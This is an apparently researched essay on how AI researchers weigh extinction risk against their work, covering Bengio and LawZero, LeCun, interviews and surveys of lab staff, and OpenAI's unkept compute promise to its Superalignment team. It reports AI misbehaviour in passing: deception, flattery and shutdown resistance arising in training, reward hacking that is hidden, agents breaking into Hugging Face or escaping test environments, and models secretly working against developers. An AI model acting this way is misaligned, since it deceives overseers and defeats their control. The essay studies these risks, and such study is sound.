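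In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument intellectually but continued his work, "somehow looking the other way". His reasons at the time were that human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also expected society to gain a great deal before any danger arrived, and it seemed difficult to design safety measures for machines nobody yet knew how to build. He was glad that other people studied safety while he tried to get neural networks to reason deliberately.

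When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had spent more than two years on a method that might supply the reasoning these models still lacked. If it did, few obstacles to human-level AI might remain. He revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. After reading more about safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to build AI agents (systems that act on their own) that people could control.

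Bengio stood to lose mostly his view of himself. He wrote that people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that it is painful to think one may have contributed to something greatly destructive. He did not want the new belief to be true, and in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he says he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to explain his change of mind, though it could more plausibly explain his earlier calm.

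That spring he signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he rejects the claim that one's own company or country must build powerful AI first, because he thinks none of them is prepared to do so safely.

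### LawZero

Bengio also changed what he works on. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Skype's founding engineer, Jaan Tallinn (Waters, 2025, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*).

Its main project, Scientist AI, is an attempt to build a system that predicts without having goals. Companies usually train a model to imitate human text and then reward it for answers that people approve of. Bengio and his colleagues think both steps can produce goals that nobody intended, and that these can lead to flattery, deception or resistance to being shut down. They set out an alternative in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises. It has two main parts:

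- The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". It can then try to explain why people write what they do, without adopting their aims or treating their opinions as facts.
- Training never rewards the system for what its answers cause. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail, and a confident "yes" would start a panic that ruins it. If the system earned credit for making its own prediction come true, it could learn to manipulate events. Bengio's team calls the absence of any such reward consequence invariance.

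Separate software would carry out actions such as searches and withhold any answer that seemed too risky. The team argues mathematically that, under stated assumptions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give many dishonest answers in a coordinated way, and the training penalises the inaccurate probabilities this would involve. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on the predictor, although LawZero is already working on such agents. In July 2026 the team was still proposing experiments to test its assumptions.

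The organisation has grown quickly. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to LawZero's funding announcement. Bengio told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers"* (2026) that recent events had led him to expect trouble sooner. In one of them, that July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawZero has therefore turned to shorter-term goals, especially showing that a different kind of training can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats at its task and tries to hide it.

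Hinton's change mostly affected public debate, whereas Bengio's moved money, staff and computing power into safety research. But like the companies he criticises, LawZero wants to build highly capable AI, believes its own method is safer and needs talented researchers to join. It chose a non-profit structure to protect itself from market and government pressure, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes. Yet Canada's industry minister welcomed the public money partly because it would help the country's industries compete. LawZero differs substantially from those companies because it has no shareholders and its predictor is not meant to act on its own, but it is still necessary to check whether its work makes AI safer.

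### How reliable the accounts are

People reconstruct their memories, and after a change of mind they can reinterpret the past to fit their new view. In 2023 Bengio described a gradual shift over a winter and spring, and presented his earlier views as arguments that he and most of his field had believed. In the 2026 letter he says that he fell into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe. He adds that "the cognitive dissonance became too much" when ChatGPT came out, which makes the change sound sudden.

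Three more years of reflection may have made Bengio more candid, but knowing that he was wrong may also have made his old beliefs look less sincere than they were. He also wrote the letter to persuade, since he wants employees to recognise themselves in him and tells them that LawZero needs people like them. The 2023 essay is probably the better guide to the order of events because he wrote it within months of them. When he uses psychological terms in 2026, he is diagnosing himself, and there is reason not to rely on that diagnosis because the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments badly underestimated their own bias.

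Second-hand reports add further errors. A 2023 BBC headline said Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* repeated the word, which Bengio says he never used.

Hinton's account is easier to check. In 2023 he said he had once thought superhuman AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, which is consistent with his telling Bostrom in 2015 that it was at least 55 years away.

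Both men were also eminent and financially secure when they spoke out, so their cases are weak evidence of what a young employee with unsold shares would do. But Bengio's case suggests that love of the work and a good opinion of oneself may be enough to make someone avoid an unwelcome conclusion, even without a company salary.

Hinton's and Bengio's well-known accounts of self-deception are also a skewed sample, because researchers who examined the risk and still think they were right to continue have no change of mind to describe. These two accounts therefore cannot establish how common self-deception is among researchers.

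### Yann LeCun's disagreement

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knows the technology and their arguments but rejects their conclusion. He argues that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, engineers can build limits into future systems and improve them gradually, as they did with aircraft engines.

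LeCun has a financial interest in the answer. He has raised $1.03 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that promises technology better able to navigate the real world than products such as ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). But he published the case for such an alternative in 2022, while he worked for Meta, so his doubts about language models predate the new company.

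If only self-deception could explain why Hinton and Bengio resisted the warnings before 2022, it should also explain LeCun's resistance, and nobody has shown that it does. Bengio may simply have held a reasonable belief about a distant technology and dropped it when the evidence changed.

### The four tests

Events could disprove some of these reasons but not others. Bengio believed human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he gave up that belief when he thought events had disproved it. Events could also disprove his newer forecast, which puts human-level AI between 2028 and 2043, and LeCun's claim about the limits of language models. LeCun's claim that intelligent machines need not seek power is harder to test before such machines exist. No event could disprove Hinton's excuse, because nobody can rerun the history of deep learning without him.

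Hinton's earlier position looks weakest on conduct. He thought superhuman AI was far off, which could explain why he did not act on that danger, and he left Google soon after his forecast changed. But the forecast cannot explain why he set aside the danger of political misuse, since in 2015 he believed that agencies such as America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology, and he carried on. Bengio changed course within months of changing his forecast, although he did not found LawZero until two years later.

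Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, passes this test more clearly. He had joined to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb, and he kept working, unhappily, while a German bomb still seemed possible. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its effort, he resigned, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat: a man of conscience in the nuclear age*. Officials suspected him of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) says the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity, much like Hinton's in 2015. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat was also looking back four decades later, and he too says he "convinced" himself of his original reason for joining.

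Agreement from people without the incentive is hard to find because the main experts on how soon AI would arrive were the people building it. Hinton's forecast was late even compared with theirs. In Bostrom's poll, the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, although The New Yorker called such surveys unscientific. Working in the field did not prevent researchers from seeing the argument, since Russell had also made his career in AI and took the danger seriously years before Bengio did.

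The last test is whether someone's reasons changed while their conclusion stayed the same. Bengio changed both after new evidence, which counts in his favour. LeCun has kept both his conclusion and his main reasons. Hinton explained his past work in 2015 by the pleasure of discovery, and in 2023 he explained the same work by saying that someone else would have done it if he hadn't. These explanations are compatible, since the first is a motive and the second a justification, but he offered the justification only after he had come to regret the work.

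## What AI company researchers say in interviews and surveys

Researchers at AI companies might deny that their work could cause a catastrophe, accept the danger and justify the work, or seldom think about it. Only those who accept the danger need to reconcile it with their work. Few employees have explained their thinking publicly at the length Hinton and Bengio have, so most of the evidence comes from private conversations, one OpenAI researcher's description of his colleagues, and surveys of the wider field. These sources give different impressions, partly because they cover different people and different questions.

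### Jasmine Sun's interviews

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, asked researchers at the leading AI companies how they expected AI to change the world. Some were friends, and others were acquaintances or strangers. Each conversation lasted about an hour and was off the record. In June 2026 she described what she had heard to Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

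Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. She says that most of the people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years, and that it is not unusual for a researcher to believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everybody. She then asked the researchers why they were building it, and whether that felt "dissonant".

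The most common answer, by Sun's account, was probably that the benefits would be worth it. Researchers described an end to disease, much longer lives, very cheap goods and a public income that would free people from unpleasant work. She thinks this vision sincerely inspires many of them.

She also encountered a widespread belief that the path of technology is already fixed, so if one company stopped, its rivals would carry on (the replaceability argument). Some people added that they could at least make the technology safer by taking part.

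Another motive was money, which people often discussed in terms of a "permanent underclass". The idea is that once machines do most of the work, people who own no part of the AI industry will have no economic power, and neither will their children. Sun says the phrase is partly an edgy joke and most people do not believe it literally. But she has spoken to many young workers who took or sought jobs at AI companies because they feared this outcome.

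A few influential people did not mind if humans lost control. One told Sun at a conference that he worried more that humans, whom he called "the monkeys", would still be running things. Another said he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun calls such views "successionist-lite" and does not think they are common inside the companies.

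Someone who would welcome rule by machines has no conflict on that point between belief and work, and so no need to rationalise. Wanting a financial stake explains why someone takes a job, but it does not justify the harm the work might do to others. According to dissonance theory, people who admit to working for the money have little need to think well of the work, just as the students who were paid twenty dollars had little need to think well of their task. Rationalisation is more likely among people who say that the benefits or the race oblige them to build.

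One person can also have several of these motives. Sun gives the example of a worried Anthropic employee who thinks rivals would continue without the company, hopes to make the technology safer, and wants a share of the profits. An enforceable agreement among the companies to stop would remove the first reason but not the third, so whether the employee supported it would show which of the two mattered more, which an interview cannot do.

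Sun does not say how many people she interviewed or how many gave each answer. The conversations were off the record, which probably made people franker about their employers but means nobody else can check what they said. Asking whether the work feels dissonant also invites a justification, even from someone who had never felt the need for one. In Sah and Loewenstein's trial, doctors found gifts more acceptable after reading a single sentence that offered an excuse. Sun also has her own view, and says she would probably not build a technology she thought so dangerous. Her interviews are good evidence of which justifications circulate inside the companies, but weak evidence of how common each one is or whether people adopted it before or after they joined.

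### Status and the choice of work

Sun has written that "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in disaster, has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She told Qureshi that this is true mainly among investors and start-ups, and less so inside the leading AI companies, where many doomers work. Technical safety research has considerable prestige there because pioneers such as Hinton have called for it.

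Sun thinks the label matters because it influences what young people do with their lives, including whether they work on safety or capabilities. It makes caution look timid, while some start-ups, such as Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labour, win attention by advertising their lack of caution. If she is right, some people never consider safety work because of the label, and a survey of company staff would not find them.

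She also describes a more direct effect on research. A friend doing an AI PhD at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to finish early to take jobs at AI companies, and had chosen dissertation topics likely to get them hired. This is a second-hand account of a single cohort, but it suggests that the companies can influence what researchers work on before paying them.

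Sun has seen independent writers and policy specialists join the companies too. This makes the third of the four tests harder to apply, because experts who take company shares are no longer disinterested, and fewer disinterested experts are left to ask.

### Leo Gao's estimate

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that most people at the company do not take the risk of extinction seriously. He was writing in an online forum discussion about how a company might come to act against its employees' wishes. He also guessed that many people who do take the risk seriously refuse to join OpenAI, and that employees who care a great deal often leave, largely because they become very stressed.

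When another participant called this insane, Gao replied that it was fairly normal. For most people, he wrote, "their job is just a job", and they care about their pay, their colleagues, their families and whether they enjoy the work. He doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. He added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had worked there, and that many recruits brought habits from Google or Amazon. He knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about extinction, and he called the circumstances complicated. He said most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy, and left for that reason.

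Other participants disputed the comparison with Amazon. One pointed out that a delivery drone does not threaten the life of the person who builds it. Another argued that indifference had not always been normal at OpenAI, and that if worried people stay away, feel sidelined and resign, the company has in effect filtered them out. This is compatible with Gao's account, because a company can lose its worried staff without any manager intending it.

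Gao's estimate conflicts with what Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic, which was that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Coxon had worked at both companies, so his impression deserves some weight, but neither man based his claim on a count. Gao was also describing a company that was growing too fast for anyone to know most of the staff. Both could be partly right if the people who do the most advanced research worry more than their colleagues.

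The difference between Gao and Sun is easier to explain. Sun spoke to people willing to spend an hour discussing what AI will do to the world, while Gao was also describing people who would rather not discuss it. Sun's interviewees also agreed most firmly about job losses, which an employee can expect without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

Another participant in the discussion noticed that employees of many AI companies believe their own company would use its power better than whichever company took its place. Some of these beliefs could be true together, since several careful companies might each be better than a careless newcomer. But if OpenAI's staff think they are more careful than Anthropic's, and Anthropic's staff think the reverse, at least one group is wrong. A survey that asked employees to rank the companies by name could measure this bias without anyone needing to know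 the true risk.

### Private worries and divided responsibility

In earlier interviews with Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department, some people expressed worries about their own employers. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. TIME described their concerns in 2024. One person said their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the human-level system it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices believed it was gaming the tests meant to detect dangerous abilities.

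Gladstone did not name these people or their companies. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that the project had collected the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid a catastrophe. The project shows that some researchers had these doubts, but not how many, because such a project attracts people who have them.

According to Harris, many of them had considered speaking publicly but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. Like the replaceability argument, this reasoning assumes that things would go worse without them. It is easier to test, though, because an employee can write down which decisions they tried to change and what happened. If years pass and none of those decisions changed, keeping their influence is no longer a good reason to stay silent.

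In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with a similar group of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom discussed extinction openly. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found the participants through its own contacts, that those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say, and that too many came from safety teams.

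Some people accept that a system may do harm but regard the harm as someone else's responsibility. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Guidelines for responsible AI ask engineers to consider how their systems might hurt people, but many of the 27 did not think such questions were within their power or part of their job. Engineers build AI systems from components that other people made, and each can assume that whoever comes earlier or later in the chain will deal with the harm.

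This resembles what Bandura called diffusion of responsibility, a form of moral disengagement. It may also describe the work accurately, because someone who writes a general-purpose component often can't know how others will use it. That excuse is weaker at a company that trains, tests and sells its own model, where the person responsible for the next step may work in the same building. But a pretraining researcher there can still leave safety to the safety team, and the safety team can leave release decisions to the executives. Widder and Nafus asked about ordinary harms, not extinction, so their interviews suggest that this might happen at the leading companies but don't show that it does.

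### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences since 2016. It published the newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but respondents had answered in December 2024. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six such venues in 2023, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

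Respondents to the survey estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. For the general version of the question, the mean estimate was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled in a single round, from 5% in 2023 to 10%. The average rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites an average of 16.2% for 2023. People tend to answer these questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. Barely more than half of respondents gave 10% or more in the new round, so slightly different answers could have put the median below 10%. Researchers probably became somewhat more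 worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

Many of those who accept the risk are also optimists. In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. They could acknowledge the danger and still build AI because, like many of the researchers Sun describes, they expect the benefits to be worth the risk.

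Respondents agreed more about safety research than about speed. In the 2024 round, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic over the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. These results give some support to the view that building should continue while safety research grows, because most respondents probably do not own shares in a leading AI company. But they have built careers in AI, so they still have an incentive to favor continued building. It also takes little effort to endorse more safety research in a survey, and the answer does not show whether the respondent does any.

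The wording of a question can change the results greatly. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the two dates differ by 56 years. The same researchers might also give quite different chances of catastrophe if the survey described the catastrophe differently.

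The low response rate is another weakness, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, or they may be too busy. AI Impacts checked the 2023 round and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about the traits it could compare, but the opinions of people who didn't respond are unknown.

AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it drew its list from. Even comparing industry with academia would therefore reveal little about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff are among the most likely to be missing. A newer poll by Cybernews, which has the same limitation, questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle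 l'humanité ?*. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and a further 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, which is more support for caution than AI Impacts found. But the poll was small and asked a different question, so the difference may not reflect a change of opinion.

A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% in a survey but rarely think about it at work. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were seriously concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. If researchers seldom think about extinction unless asked, Gao's account would be compatible with the survey. This would also support the suggestion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone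 Dies* that many people who discuss extinction do not believe in it as they believe in everyday dangers.

### Why one survey cannot show who changed their mind

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event began, their median answer was already around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes much of the gap to the kind of person who chose to attend, along with differences in the question and the date. Anyone who had surveyed the audience only afterwards might have mistaken this selection effect for persuasion by the speakers.

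A survey inside an AI company has the same problem. Suppose half of all qualified researchers are seriously worried about extinction, but a survey finds that only 10 of a company's 50 researchers are. That result could have come about in at least three ways.

| What happened | Worried when they joined | Not worried when they joined | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried people declined offers | 10 | 40 | None |
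| Worried people changed their minds | 25 | 25 | 15 stopped worrying |
| Worried people resigned | 40 | 40 | 30 worried people left |

Cognitive dissonance or motivated reasoning could explain the second history, but so could good evidence that the company is careful. The other histories don't require either explanation. Gao's account combines the first and third histories. A company that recruits people because they are worried could start with a disproportionate number of worried employees, and a survey would then find a high level of worry even if many of them had since become less worried.

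AI Impacts draws a new list of recent authors for each round of its survey, so the rise in its median could mean that researchers changed their minds, that the mix of researchers changed, or both. Telling these apart would require surveying the same people each time.

### A study that could separate them

Researchers independent of the companies could question applicants before any of them received an offer. They would need to keep questioning everyone, including those who declined an offer, were rejected or later resigned. Otherwise the study would lose track of worried people who never joined a company or who left.

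Suppose that before receiving job offers from AI companies, people who go on to accept put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average, and people who go on to decline put it at 25%. Two years later the averages are 12% and 23%, so the gap has grown from 5 points to 11. The original 5 points reflect selection, because they existed before anyone started work. The other 6 arose afterwards, because the average fell by 8 points among those who joined and by only 2 among those who declined. Comparing the two groups also removes the effect of news that reached both.

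Those 6 points could still have a cause other than money. Employees see internal tests and safety measures that outsiders do not, and may reasonably become less afraid. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of money, the researchers could ask employees again just before and just after their shares vest, which is when employees own them outright and can resign without losing them. Vesting makes leaving less costly but gives employees no new information about AI, so if their estimates of the danger rose soon afterwards, the shares had probably been lowering those estimates.

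The absence of a jump would prove less, because employees know the date in advance and may adjust their views gradually, and they keep a financial stake until they sell their vested shares. The date of sale is less reliable to study because people choose when to sell, and some may sell because they have become worried.

The order of the questions would also matter. An open question about what worries people most should come before any mention of extinction. The researchers could then ask for the chance of catastrophe by a fixed year and for a ranking of the companies by how careful they are. Finally, they could ask each employee to write down what would make them resign. With those answers, the researchers could apply the first two of the four tests to ordinary employees, because they could later check whether what an employee described had happened and whether the employee resigned.

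Privacy is the main practical obstacle to tracking employees' views over time. AIWI, a non-profit that works on protection for AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey that asks staff at six AI companies about their concerns and what stops them from raising them. It does not record IP addresses, and respondents do not have to name their employer. This encourages honesty but makes it hard to match one person's answers from year to year. A code that only the respondent knows would help, but it would not fully protect people in small teams, where a manager might be able to identify someone from a starting date and a vesting date.

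## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for alignment

Researchers' stated beliefs in interviews and surveys can be compared with how their company divides its computing power. That division shows the company's priorities, because a chip that one team is using is unavailable to the others. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it then had to controlling a superintelligence. Less than a year later it dissolved the team it had created for this work, and people familiar with the team said the team had never received anything close to that amount.

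### The wording of the promise

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way to control it. Existing methods relied on people to supervise a model and would stop working once the model was much smarter than its supervisors. Sutskever and Leike would lead a new team, Superalignment, which aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

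The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it at vast scale. Before relying on it, the team would use AI models to help people check the work of other models, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model. It would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to test whether its methods detected them. All of this involved training and running models, so the team needed many of the specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs).

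In the summary at the top of the announcement, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". ("Compute" means computing power.) Further down, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for solving superintelligence alignment.

"Secured to date" most naturally means a fixed amount, the computing power OpenAI owned or had contracted for by July 2023. The Decoder read it that way, writing of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post worded it as if the computing power would be secured over the four years, which makes the promise sound like it also covers a share of future purchases.

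The announcement was also unclear about who would receive the computing power. The summary mentions it in the same sentence as the new team, but the later passage calls the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and says OpenAI expects many other teams to contribute. Even so, Sutskever and Leike limited what the computing power was for by describing the team's work as additional to what OpenAI was already doing to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

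OpenAI also did not publish a schedule for providing the computing power. A source told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total at the end.

These differences matter because AI companies keep buying chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its total every year.

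| Year beginning in July | OpenAI's total | A fifth of the 2023 total | That amount as a share of the current total | A fifth of the current total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 2024 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| 2025 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 80 |
| 2026 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 160 |

By the last year, a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would be eight times as much as a fifth of its 2023 stock. If the promise meant 5 units a year, alignment's share of the total would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. If OpenAI gave 1 unit in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 in the fourth, the last instalment would still be only about 2% of that year's total. OpenAI could therefore meet the literal terms of the promise with a small part of its computing power, and on the most lenient reading, nobody could say before July 2027 that it had broken the promise.

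At the time, Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### Refused requests and Leike's resignation

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that OpenAI never set the promised computing power aside. The team received far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra GPUs between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source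 said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days after the staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power grew worse after this, and another said it had existed from the beginning.

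Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" and had reached "a breaking point", as CNN (2024) reported. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and he thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other work in the company. Later that month, Leike joined Anthropic, which also builds powerful AI, to continue similar research.

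Kahn's sources were anonymous, and none gave a figure for what the team received. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But they agreed on the main point, Leike supported it under his own name, and the sources had reason to keep quiet. Departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they did not sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Altman said he had not known of this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would remove it. The sources probably shared a bias, though, since most research teams would like more computing power than they get.

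### OpenAI's answer

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to improve with each new model. They also said OpenAI would change its approach, putting much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe.

That summer five US senators, including Brian Schatz, wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices. In the letter, which Schatz's office released, they asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the percentage was. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July without giving a figure. He said that OpenAI still upheld the commitment, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The next day Altman wrote, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that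 "as we said last july" OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

Kwon was right that the original promise was not for one team alone. But OpenAI made it for superintelligence alignment, and described the safety of current products as separate work. If the promise covers all safety research, filters against misuse and tests of the next ChatGPT model could count towards the fifth, and OpenAI could fulfil the promise without any research on superintelligence.

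The broader version has some merit. Leike himself had argued in a 2023 interview that researchers did not need to work out directly how to align a vastly superhuman system, and that aligning the next generation of models was a much easier problem. Work on current models may therefore serve the original purpose, if its methods carry over to stronger ones.

OpenAI also continued to do alignment research after May 2024, through the reassigned Superalignment staff and others. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who became head of safety systems in 2024, oversaw work on model alignment and on tests for dangerous abilities. This does not show how much computing power alignment research received.

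The number of people working on alignment at OpenAI appears to have fallen. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he lost trust in the company's leaders, that about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained in August 2024. He was a critic counting former colleagues, and it is debatable who belongs in such a group. If he was roughly right, departures had changed the makeup of the group within months.

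### The 2025 clause and later reorganisations

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for catastrophic abilities and decides what safeguards they need. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

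The clause turns the replaceability argument into company policy. The argument makes most sense for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from a rival's unprotected model gains little from OpenAI's. It makes less sense for loss of control, because OpenAI's agents are no less dangerous when they escape their test environment just because a rival's agents can do the same. The clause also gives OpenAI a reason to watch its least careful competitor, although the company has to defend any change in public.

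OpenAI has rearranged its safety teams several times since. In February 2026 it closed its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo took to be a successor to Superalignment. The team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned in July. Heidecke left the same month, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Stan noted that OpenAI had now placed safety under a research leader twice in less than two years. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also listed the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

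In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in both accounts senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether this still amounts to a team. Reorganisations like these are weak evidence about priorities, because reporting to a research executive may make it easier for a safety team to get models and chips, or may make the team easier to overrule.

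OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring, which checks models for misbehaviour while they work, added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That happens to be close to the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI had promised for alignment. Monitoring may be an important safeguard, and it shows that OpenAI will accept a large cost for safety, but it is not research into how to align a superintelligence.

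In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. The organisations will examine, among other things, whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the four assignments that ITPro describes covers how much computing power safety research receives. That same week California sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, a claim no court has yet ruled on.

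### Researchers, managers or a vague promise

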